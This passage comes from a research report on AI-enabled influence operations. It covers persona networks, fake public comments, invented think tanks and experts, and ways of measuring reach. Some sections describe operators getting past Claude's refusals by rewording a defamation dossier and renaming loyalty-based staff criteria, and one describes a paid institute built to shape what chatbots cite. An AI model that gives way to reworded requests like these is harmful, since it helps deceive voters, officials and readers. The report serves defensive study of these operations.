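BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to a tool rather than producing articles as LKM did. Anthropic, which calls the case GTG-84005, linked the company to a platform for manipulating elections, mainly in Malaysia. The platform was presented as a product for cyber intelligence and countering disinformation, but its documentation advertised it as a "military-grade" system for political operations.

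The platform combined several products that a client might otherwise buy separately. One part used census data and millions of voter records to profile voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies and look for divisions over race, religion and royalty. Another managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X. The platform also included the setting for artificial views mentioned in the second chapter, and the request for a million views was made to support the sitting prime minister. A news site called Malaysia Pulse took articles from real Malaysian outlets, had a model rewrite them several times, and published them under invented bylines. It also reprinted Russian and Chinese state media without crediting them. The operators also produced dossiers of made-up allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations.

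Much of Claude's work here was programming. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to build dashboards for running the accounts and tracking the results. Claude refused some requests. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation, for example, but the operators negotiated milder wording and kept building.

The request for views does not show that the prime minister or his government knew about the platform. Anthropic names no paying customer. The operators were seeking a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that they got one. The dashboards recorded millions of likes and views for one senior official, but those figures came from the operators' own software, which was partly designed to manufacture views. The operators registered the domain for Malaysia Pulse in May 2026, and Anthropic's internal detection systems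 found the account a few months later at most. Anthropic saw no sign that the material had spread to real communities.

Selling access could also help a firm avoid blame, since the customer picks the targets and the seller can call itself a software company. That defence would be weak in this case because the people behind the platform also wrote false allegations against named individuals.

### Networks run by agents

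Both of these firms depended on a hosted model, so the provider could find and block them. In September 2026 The New York Times published an investigation of operators who used Chinese open-weight models instead. The Jerusalem Post's *China, Iran, Israeli groups weaponize AI* (2026) summarises the findings. US intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. The operators used the models as agents that opened networks of accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and posted false information about politics and current events. The Iranian network posed as American citizens, according to Walla's *צבא הבוטים החדש* (2026), a Hebrew summary whose title means "The new bot army".

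US officials told the newspaper that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating accounts to coordinating messages. If so, these networks are closer to the definition of a swarm than Anthropic's 2025 case was. But outsiders have less to check than in the earlier cases, where a provider had seen the prompts and could describe them. Much of the public account here depends on officials of a government that is a rival of both China and Iran. Meta gave the general picture some support in August 2026, when it reported that malicious operators had embedded AI in automated systems that produce and distribute content with little human intervention.

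The evidence is better for IntelEye because the company has confirmed part of the story. IntelEye is based in Tel Aviv, and its founders used to work for NSO Group, the maker of the Pegasus spyware. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, said the company had bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to agents running on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, but Sellek said they had little success. The investigation found that they published material both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections.

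The loss of nine in ten accounts fits the earlier suggestion that getting and keeping accounts limits a network more than writing posts does. The officials' description also needs qualifying, because IntelEye bought these accounts rather than having its agents create them.

### How to tell research from a campaign

"IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns," Sellek told the Times, describing the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and how to detect it. This could be true, since security companies attack systems to find their weaknesses, and anyone who studies fake accounts needs some to study. But a hired operator who had been caught would also have good reason to give this explanation. Evidence that one would expect to find in only one of the two cases would help.

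A plan written before the work starts would help distinguish a study from a political campaign. A study of weak safeguards would record which harmful requests the model refused, and a study of detection would record how many accounts each platform removed and how quickly. A campaign would be more likely to track the popularity of a candidate or slogan. The plan should also include an end date and arrangements for the accounts afterwards.

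Payment records matter just as much. If a party or a candidate's supporters paid for the comments, it was a campaign, whatever else the company learned from it. If IntelEye paid for them itself, its sales material would be worth reading, because a firm can run a live test partly to show future customers what it can do. That would be research only in a loose sense.

The company could also show that it had told the platforms about the test, beforehand or soon after, and given them a list of the accounts. If, for illustration, half of genuine research projects would do this but only one campaign in fifty would, a documented warning would multiply by 25 the odds that the work was research. The real figures may differ, but the warning would be strong evidence. The mixture of posts for and against Netanyahu is much weaker evidence, because an experiment might need both kinds, but so might a firm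 that had two clients or wanted to inflame a quarrel. The mixture would be more informative if logs showed that the company had assigned the two positions at random.

IntelEye's agents joined a real political argument before an election, and the company would also have to explain which question it could not have answered in a safer way. Researchers at NATO StratCom COE, for example, buy fake engagement every year but direct it at their own non-political posts. Orlando and colleagues studied coordination among agents in a network with no human users.

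Records held by a platform, a bank or the seller of the accounts would be stronger evidence than a plan the company produced after the newspaper called. IntelEye does not appear to have published any of this evidence. Proof of a research purpose would change what one should think of the company's motives, but the accounts would still have misled the voters who read them, because those voters had no way of knowing about that purpose.

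### False fronts from Russia and Iran

An operation can also rely on a few invented people with respectable jobs. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two such cases, which the company named "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines".

Dark Clark, an operation run from Russia, targeted Latin America, where it mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that its front, the Social Research Center, presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in the region and on relations with India. The operators controlled the centre through an invented woman called Mia Clark. Under her name, they hired researchers in Latin America, paid their salaries and directed their work, according to Lautman (2026) in *OpenAI Disrupts Another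 Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. This differs from a typical persona network, in which a few real people operate many invented personas. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. OpenAI believes that the employees did not know they were working for Russians.

According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to unnamed superiors. They also used it for some of the deception, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one report, they said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian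 outlet reported on one such event, and a Polish report about it drew a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, its first at that level.

The press coverage is real, but the claim that the Russians caused the event comes largely from their own reports, and OpenAI warns that they also took credit for things they had nothing to do with. It is also uncertain who they worked for. OpenAI found possible links to Politology but could not establish that it ran Dark Clark. Politology is a successor to the network of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who was behind both the Wagner Group and the Internet Research Agency. Leaked documents that the journalism network Forbidden Stories described in February 2026 indicate that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over Politology.

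The Bogus Bylines operation used seven invented journalists, supposedly from Western countries, to place articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles and write pitches to editors. Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One of the seven, Ervin B. Hoskins, claimed to be an American freelance writer, but Instagram's information placed the account in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

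Some of these placements were easier to get than others. NPR, citing NBC News, reports that the British site Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. Another persona posted on the American site Daily Kos, in a community section where anyone can sign up and publish without prior staff review. The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted little attention.

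OpenAI thought this activity looked like a commercial campaign for hire, although where the accounts seemed to originate and what the articles were about could suggest an Iranian state operation. It could not identify the operator. If OpenAI is right, the case belongs with LKM and BBS as much as with government campaigns, and the client may or may not have been a state.

A false front can operate without a working staff. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a self-styled expert community in Israel with an index of national "sovereignty" favorable to Russia. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting it. The articles on its website did not come from OpenAI's models, and 34 of the 36 that OpenAI checked were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. A few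 real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators. According to CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the institute has disputed Le Monde's reporting on the case.

### What firms and states automate

The table compares the hired firms with operators that work, or appear to work, for states. It omits Bogus Bylines, which could belong in either column.

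| Task | Hired firms | State and state-aligned operators |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the message | People | People, sometimes with manuals that a model helped to write |
| Writing | Models, in bulk | Models translate, edit and draft; employees write or rework much of the material |
| Running accounts | Mostly software | Agents in the Chinese and Iranian networks; a mixture elsewhere |
| Reaching an audience | Their own invented news sites and fake accounts | State broadcasters, real news outlets and false institutions, as well as fake accounts |
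| Managing the work | Dashboards | Models write reports, contracts and criteria for assessing staff |

State operators used language models for a lot of office work. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who supplied stories to a radio station founded by the Wagner Group. Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. It also wrote the criteria the operators used to score the staff's articles, and recommended whom to keep or dismiss. A human newsroom still broadcast the material every day. KPBS (2025) reports that the operators of a campaign OpenAI linked to China had ChatGPT write a performance review of the campaign, and that the network's behaviour closely matched the review. Iranian propaganda institutions used Claude for campaign plans and operating manuals, while one of them had dozens of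 activists repackaging material from the security services.

The difference probably comes from what each side already has. A hired firm sells posts, articles and views, and every hour of human work reduces its profit. A state institution often has employees, broadcasters and superiors who want paperwork, so a model saves the most time on office work. A shortage of staff may therefore predict automation better than the client's identity does. A single person in Bangladesh ran one of the most automated operations in Anthropic's report, with no known firm or state involved. This person wrote a program that requested fake political news from Claude in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. A second program was built to schedule the videos on YouTube a month ahead. Anthropic found no proof that the party the videos supported had directed or paid for them.

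Some state operations are also exceptions. The Chinese and Iranian networks in the Times investigation reportedly automated nearly everything, and an operation that Anthropic traced to officials of the United Arab Emirates managed about 300 fake influencer accounts. The evidence is uneven because a provider sees only the work that passes through its own models. Articles that look human-written to OpenAI may have come from another company's model, and the French agency may have had editors whom Anthropic never saw.

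In the cases that providers could observe, people still set the political aims, chose the targets and dealt with the model's objections. When Claude flagged that the Central African staff scores rewarded political loyalty, the operator renamed the criteria in neutral terms and kept using them. People also had to win the trust of outsiders, which included keeping Mia Clark's employees convinced that they had a normal job and, at BBS, pursuing the Malaysian regulator.

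Models have also made it easier for operators to exaggerate their results. Dark Clark's operators had ChatGPT write up successes that were not theirs, and BBS's dashboards counted views that its own software had produced. The superiors or clients who receive such claims may be no better able to check them than the public is.

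## Manipulating policy decisions

Policy manipulation means deceiving officials about what the public or independent experts think. Officials often depend on other people's accounts of public opinion and have few ways to check them. An operator can invent citizens who write to a regulator, or experts and institutions whose views seem independent.

Lobbying is different because the official knows whom the lobbyist represents. A gas company's lobbyist may exaggerate the cost of a rule, but the official can discount the claim because of its source. A campaign writes the text of a form letter, but the supporters who sign it are real people who agreed to send it, and hundreds of identical letters make the campaign's role obvious. A farmer who asks a chatbot to put a complaint about a water rule into better English doesn't deceive anyone either, as long as the complaint is the farmer's own.

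Software can make the distinction between a form letter and this kind of help less clear. A campaign can use a model to turn one message into thousands of different letters, each approved by a supporter with a click. The supporters are real, but the official can't see that the letters share a source and may think each took someone an evening to write. Such letters can accurately show how many people agree but exaggerate how much they care. If the model adds a personal story that never happened, the letter is deceptive even though the person who signed it holds the opinion.

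### Invented citizens

Before adopting a rule, a US federal agency usually has to publish a proposal and invite comments. Marcum and Paine (2026) explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot* that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require the agency to consider how many comments it gets. The substance of the arguments is what matters. When announcing a panel on the subject, the Federalist Society, an American legal organisation, described a "major disconnect" between the public, which tends to see commenting as a vote, and regulators, who value technical information. Fake comments make most sense as an attempt to outnumber opposing comments.

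In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. Arbel (2021) reported that the New York attorney general later found nearly 18 million of them were fake. According to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*, about 8.5 million came from a secret campaign by the largest broadband companies, which wanted the repeal, and about 7.7 million came from one college student, who opposed it.

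The companies had paid more than $4 million to lead generators, firms that collect people's details for marketers. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) adds that investigators found no evidence that the companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. The hired firms had impersonated millions of real Americans. Schneier's *AIs and Fake Comments* reports that three of them agreed to pay nearly $4 million in fines, and calls the fake comments crude. Some differed only in whether they used "FCC" or the commission's full name. Only 6% of all the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total. The FCC's chairman already favoured the repeal, which went through, so the fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome.

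Two years later, Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, showed that a language model could avoid the repetition. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes a program that wrote and submitted 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes. Weiss stopped once the program had written more than half of all the comments submitted, and then withdrew the program's comments. People who tried could not tell machine-written comments from human ones. Weiss found little on most such websites except a text box and a submit button, and told Harvard (2020) that "a very novice coder" could do the same.

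*How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, published by Brookings, describes an experiment by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University, who tested whether elected politicians would also mistake machine-written letters for human ones. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's best model in 2020, on these letters and had it write new ones. They then sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by the model, to about 7,200 state legislators. They counted the replies, assuming that a busy legislator would not answer a message that was clearly machine-written.

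Legislators replied to the machine-written emails only about two percentage points less often than to the students' emails. The reply rates were almost identical for gun control and health care. On education, the model's emails had a slightly higher reply rate, though this could be chance. Their rate was lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, but only by about four points.

However, the students' emails were also fake constituent letters. The experiment therefore shows that a model could already replace a hired writer in 2020, but not whether legislators would have treated a genuine constituent differently. A reply is also weak evidence of influence, since an office may thank everyone who writes. Some legislators noticed mistakes, such as a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father. Current models make far fewer errors of this kind.

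### The Southern California emails

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have encouraged a switch from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda draw five comments or fewer. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, which calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility. He did not answer questions about who had paid.

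The agency's staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. According to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*, five answered. Two had sent their emails, and three knew nothing about them. The three false emails show that something went wrong, but five answers are too few to estimate how many others were false. The share in the sample could be anywhere from less than 2%, if everyone who stayed silent had sent an email, to almost 99%, if none of them had. The staff also found several messages that came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Another email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had drafted.

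CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign, though it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. He says the company approached more than half a million people from its own database. If so, about 4% of them agreed to send a letter, which is believable for a list of likely supporters. The published evidence doesn't show whether the campaign was mostly genuine, with some forged or careless entries, or mostly fake. It also doesn't show how much of the text a model wrote.

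It is also unclear whether the emails changed the result. Agency insiders thought they almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", though a consultant has an obvious reason to say so. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board of a legal challenge if it tried to ban or penalise gas appliances.

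Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. Takemura reports that two county commissioners in North Carolina answered emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the constituents named as senders had not sent them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments submitted in their names against air-quality rules. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes seemingly fake messages against renewable energy in several communities. According to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026), Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments supporting a federal proposal on retirement savings in August 2026, out of nearly 45,000 comments on the proposal in all, and found some in the names of dead people.

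None of these reports proves that a language model wrote the comments. Where journalists could check, they mostly found that somebody had used real people's names without permission, as investigators had also found in 2017. Using a real name adds a risk, because the real person can complain, which a generated persona can't. Whoever sent the comments probably took that risk because local politicians want to hear from their own constituents, so a letter has more influence if it carries the name of someone who lives in the district.

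### Chinese accounts in American debates about AI

Invented citizens can also post comments to the public, where officials may see them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The users of the first group probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. Posing as Americans from various backgrounds, they wrote comments saying that AI data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. Accounts on X posted these comments with links to real news stories about the power market.

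The second group criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Its users asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. Related accounts on X falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI placed the activity in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, and most of the posts got little or no response.

OpenAI has a stake in the debate over data centres, because it needs them and was itself a target, but it acknowledges that the operators were exploiting existing concerns about energy prices. Exposing the accounts can mislead officials too, if a legislator takes it as a reason to dismiss constituents who are worried about their bills. Almost nobody read the accounts, so they can't explain much of the opposition to data centres.

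### Invented experts

Fake expertise can work on a much smaller scale than fake public opinion, because an official may consult only one or two experts on a subject. The Russian operators who used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute could point to the experts claimed on its website, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. The site also listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), but CFR said none of them had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner. The site presented an Australian professor of food science as an expert on migration and credited the professor with an article that three other people had written.

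Meta found that the operators had copied real articles and had also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic websites. The institute's sovereignty index may have been its most useful product, because a speechwriter can quote a country's rank without checking how it was calculated. There is no public evidence that an official did so. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three. Most of its posts got few views, but most of its Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

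The Hanover Institute for Public Policy is a harder case because it names its sponsor. Piro, an American marketing firm, created it for the Israeli government's advertising agency. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) describes a small notice at the bottom of the page that discloses this. The institute published more than 100 reports on Israel and the Palestinians within about ten days in August 2026. The reports have no named authors, and an AI detector rated 11 of 12 as machine-written with high confidence, though such tools make mistakes. Invoices that 404 Media examined totaled $1 million.

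Piro has registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for foreign governments to disclose it, and it files the reports with the Justice Department. The institute says it leaves out authors' names because findings should stand on their sources and the subject attracts harassment. Daniel Rosenberg, a co-founder of Piro, says the firm puts accurate facts on the public record. Some of the reports contradict the Israeli government. According to one, there is only weak evidence that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents, a theory the prime minister has promoted.

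The small notice is more of a problem because the institute's likely audience includes language models. Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", which aims to shape what chatbots say about a client, and the institute's website includes a file that helps language models read the site. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659* records that ChatGPT and Perplexity, when tested, cited the institute in reply to neutral questions. Orr Bueno (2026), in *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*, argues that older front groups tried to persuade people, whereas this kind tries to convince machines that an independent institution exists.

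One of the reports, the Hanover Institute's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026), is presented as a "first-party study" of popular videos. It found contested claims, mostly favouring the Palestinian side, in 19 of them. A legislator's assistant who reads the report on the website can find out that one party to the conflict paid for it. If a chatbot repeats the figure and cites only an institute for public policy, the assistant doesn't learn who paid. The institute has then misled an official even though it disclosed its sponsor. How often this happens is unknown.

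Anthropic describes the most direct attempt to deceive officials with false experts and witnesses, an operation it calls GTG-84002 and links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The operator gave Claude a standing instruction file that described a campaign to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, around the world. The campaign included the fake influencer accounts mentioned in the previous chapter. The operator also created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published human-rights reports that the state had written.

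The operator had Claude write testimony for two named people to deliver at the 62nd session of the United Nations Human Rights Council. The operation used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights group to make the speakers seem like independent local witnesses. The operator's instructions kept the UAE, which Anthropic calls a party to the conflict in Sudan, out of both speeches. The operator also compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament, and on UN investigators who had criticised the UAE's conduct.

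Anthropic's account is inconsistent about whether the testimony was delivered. Its list of trends includes testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case description the company says it can't confirm whether any testimony reached its audience. The second statement is more specific and safer to rely on. The deception lay in presenting a government's case as the experience of independent Sudanese, rather than in writing the speech for someone else, which is normal in diplomacy, where a witness may also need help with the language.

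### Why small numbers can be enough

Personas can directly distort a public consultation because their comments can be counted alongside those of real people. If 40 people comment on a local rule, 30 for it and 10 against, then 50 personas commenting against it turn the majority into a minority without persuading anybody. Personas can't vote in an election, so an operator who wants to overturn a majority of 10,000 has to change the minds of at least 5,001 real voters.

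Most consultations are small enough to manipulate this way. Marcum and Paine counted 19.77 million published comments on about 62,000 US federal rulemakings, an average of roughly 317 each. A few controversial proposals account for much of the total, so a typical one gets far fewer. There are also few decision-makers. In Southern California, the rules would have passed if two board members had voted the other way. On a technical question, one credible witness may influence the decision more than a thousand letters.

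A small number of comments matters less where officials follow the law and consider only the arguments. A large number can also expose a campaign, as in Southern California, where the volume made staff suspicious. An operator may not need any comments to impress journalists. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe how the US government's website let anyone who attached a file enter the number of people they represented, up to 999,999. In their test, the displayed count for one proposal rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about research grants when the true figure was about 164,000. The government stopped asking for this number in September 2026.

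### What agencies can do

In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, published *Adoption of Recommendations*, which included advice on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed public comments. In October 2026, it asked for public input on how agencies process comments. An agency's main options are to verify identities, check a sample of signatories, or weigh the arguments and ignore the number of comments.

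Verifying identities would stop most comments from invented people and make it harder to use a stolen name. The Southern California agency is considering a secure portal for comments. But a strict check shuts out people without the right documents and deters those with reason to stay anonymous, such as a nurse who wants to describe conditions at her hospital. It takes everyone else more time, and those with only a mild interest will give up first. Proof-of-personhood schemes, which aim to confirm that someone is a unique human without revealing who, might reduce these problems. Still, no identity check can show whether the person wrote the comment or believes it.

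Checking a sample puts the work on the agency. If a tenth of the comments are false and 50 randomly chosen signatories reply, the chance that all 50 are genuine is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the agency would almost certainly discover the problem. But to get 50 replies at Southern California's response rate, it would have to contact about 1,700 people. Invented people don't reply either, and the agency can't tell them apart from real people who ignore official email. Phone calls and posted letters would help, since a letter returned undelivered is also evidence.

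A sample check takes most genuine participants only a minute, but some may feel threatened when a government office asks whether they really criticised it. The agency also has to keep the comments of people who don't answer. Otherwise, in Southern California, 167 of the 172 people would have had their comments discarded for missing or ignoring an email.

If an agency weighs arguments instead of counting comments, a thousand fake letters that make the same point count for no more than one. This approach fits US law and needs no identity checks, but it favours organisations that can pay lawyers and economists. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of comments on AI rules, left out 10,452 comments of less than two pages because they were unlikely to contain much substance. Individuals wrote nearly 80% of them. An agency that used the same filter would mostly be ignoring private citizens.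 It would also lose information, because ten thousand honest letters objecting that a fee is too high are some evidence of hardship, even if none contains an argument.

Language models could reduce this disadvantage by helping people without lawyers explain their case. But weighing arguments does not protect against false evidence. A persona can describe an asthma attack that never happened, and a fake institute can supply a well-argued report.

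*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a compromise in which software groups comments by the issues they raise. The agency would count form letters as a sign of public interest but not as independent evidence, and would flag near-identical comments generated by one source. This would make large consultations easier to read, though an operator could still inflate the measure of public interest with letters that differ enough to avoid being flagged.

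An agency would be safer using comments to learn what the arguments are and a random-sample poll to learn how many people agree, because an operator can't add personas to a sample that the agency draws itself. Kreps and Kriner suggest polls and town meetings to legislators for similar reasons. But polls cost money, and many people in the sample will never have heard of the proposal. The agency would still need comments to find the few people whom a rule affects badly.

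Invented experts are easier to check because there are fewer of them. One email to any of the CFR experts on the Burke institute's list would have exposed the claim. Officials could also ask all witnesses to disclose who drafted and paid for their statements. The burden would fall mainly on small groups and exiles without a well-known institution to vouch for them. A genuine Sudanese witness may endanger colleagues by naming them in public, so a body like the Human Rights Council would need a way to take those answers in confidence.

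## What is known about reach and persuasion

An operator who uses personas to inflate the number of responses to a public consultation doesn't have to persuade anyone. But most persona networks address the public, and their effects there are harder to establish. The following four claims are easily confused, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the next: that operators produce more content, that more people see it, that some of those people change their minds, and that votes, purchases or policies change as a result.

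The Internet Research Agency's campaign around the 2016 American election shows that a campaign can reach many people without measurably persuading them. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a team of 400 people published almost 1,000 items a week at its height and reached an estimated 126 million users on Facebook alone. As the first chapter noted, researchers who studied the agency's Twitter posts detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

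SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous measure of influence is a change in behaviour from what would probably have happened without the campaign. That comparison is hard to make for a real operation, because the people who saw the posts usually differ from those who didn't.

A large output can have a small effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a persona network writes a million posts about an election. Most views come from its own accounts, but 100,000 real people see at least one post. Half of them already agree with the message. Of the other 50,000, one in 200 changes their mind, which makes 250 people. By election day, four in five of them have returned to their original view, and one in five of the remaining 50 votes differently, so the million posts change ten votes. Doubling the output would probably add no more than another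 ten. But if a television presenter with five million viewers repeats one of the posts, the same rates give 500 changed votes.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators rarely know whether anyone changed their mind, so they usually rate an operation by how far its content has travelled. Ben Nimmo, the OpenAI investigator quoted earlier, devised the Breakout Scale for this purpose in 2020. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* defines its six categories:

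- Category One: the content stays in one community on one platform.
- Category Two: it spreads through one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
- Category Three: it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- Category Four: mainstream media amplify it.
- Category Five: celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
- Category Six: it triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

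The table gives the ratings from Anthropic's September 2026 report.

| Operation | Category | Where the content went |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan posts for a minister and shops | One | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
| LKM's invented newsrooms (France) | Two | Its own websites and accounts on X |
| BBS's election platform (Malaysia) | Two | Several platforms, with no sign that real communities took it up |
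| Iranian exile opposition network | Two | Its own media outlets and amplifier accounts |
| Iranian propaganda institutions | Three | Several platforms, including channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards |
| Fake news favouring a Bangladeshi party | Three | Channels and profiles on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok |
| UAE campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Three | Several social media platforms |
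| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Four | Daily radio broadcasts, Telegram and local news outlets |
| Staff of Russian state media | Not rated | The outlets' own channels, including live broadcasts |

A higher category doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. A single operator in Bangladesh received a higher category than the French agency with its thousands of articles, because videos matching the operator's output appeared on several channels across three platforms. Anthropic found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond those channels' audiences.

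Broadcasters also make the ratings harder to interpret. The exile network, which the company linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, used satellite television and shortwave radio but stayed in Category Two because the outlets were its own. The Central African operation reached Category Four partly through a radio station that the Wagner Group had founded, and this is hardly independent uptake either. The local news outlets that carried the operation's material are better evidence of a breakout. Still, radio and television gave the operations in the report their widest real audiences, while most of the other content got little or no genuine engagement.

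The scale also misses operations that aren't meant to go viral. In the exile network, for example, operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to Claude. A few dozen such conversations could matter a great deal to the people involved without moving the operation up a category. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes also measuring one-to-one conversations, how well personas have settled into a community, and what language models have absorbed.

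### What cheap content achieves

*Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika report by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, reviewed seven well-documented operations and several smaller ones, and found that they had limited reach among real users. CopyCop, a Russian-linked operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, some with the operators' prompts left in the articles. Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but its videos failed to attract organic engagement. Anyone can buy views, so a large view count may not even be good evidence for the second of the four claims.

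Graphika's *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025) describes a network more like the personas covered in this report. More than 500 Telegram accounts posed as ordinary people, such as Americans living near the southern border, and commented from a pro-Russian viewpoint. In December 2024 a channel posted a video of a Peruvian policeman dressed as the Grinch raiding a drug den. Within minutes the personas had left 28 comments, many of them indignant about American policy and some about Ukraine. They answered a skincare advertisement with 45 comments on immigration and the war between Israel and Hamas. Users complained about bots, and administrators deleted posts and banned accounts. The operators could produce plenty of text in several languages, but neither a person nor a machine was checking whether the comments suited the conversation.

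That is a failure of orchestration, and newer systems may avoid it. The agent-run networks from China, Iran and Israel apparently still had this problem in September 2026, since *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), the original New York Times report, calls them crude. A month later, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams to come first, in which people supply local knowledge and credibility and models produce content in volume.

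Propaganda written with AI can still persuade the people who read it. *Generative propaganda* (Wack and colleagues, 2025) examined a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it began using AI. The site roughly doubled its output and covered more topics. The researchers then showed articles from both periods to 880 American adults, according to ScienceBlog's *AI supercharges Russian propaganda machine without losing its punch*. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* reports that both sets were persuasive, with no significant difference in agreement or in how credible readers found the site. A sample of that size could miss a small difference. Participants also read articles the researchers gave them, so the study provides evidence about output and some about persuasion, but none about reach.

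A Clemson University study measured exposure on X to false stories spread by a Russian campaign called Storm-1516. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with two of the researchers, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill. Their team followed 11 invented stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. Each story contained a word that people hardly ever used in connection with him, such as "Cartier". The researchers compared the share of posts mentioning Zelenskyy that contained this word before and after the story appeared. In the week after its release, the average story accounted for about 8% of all posts about him on the platform.

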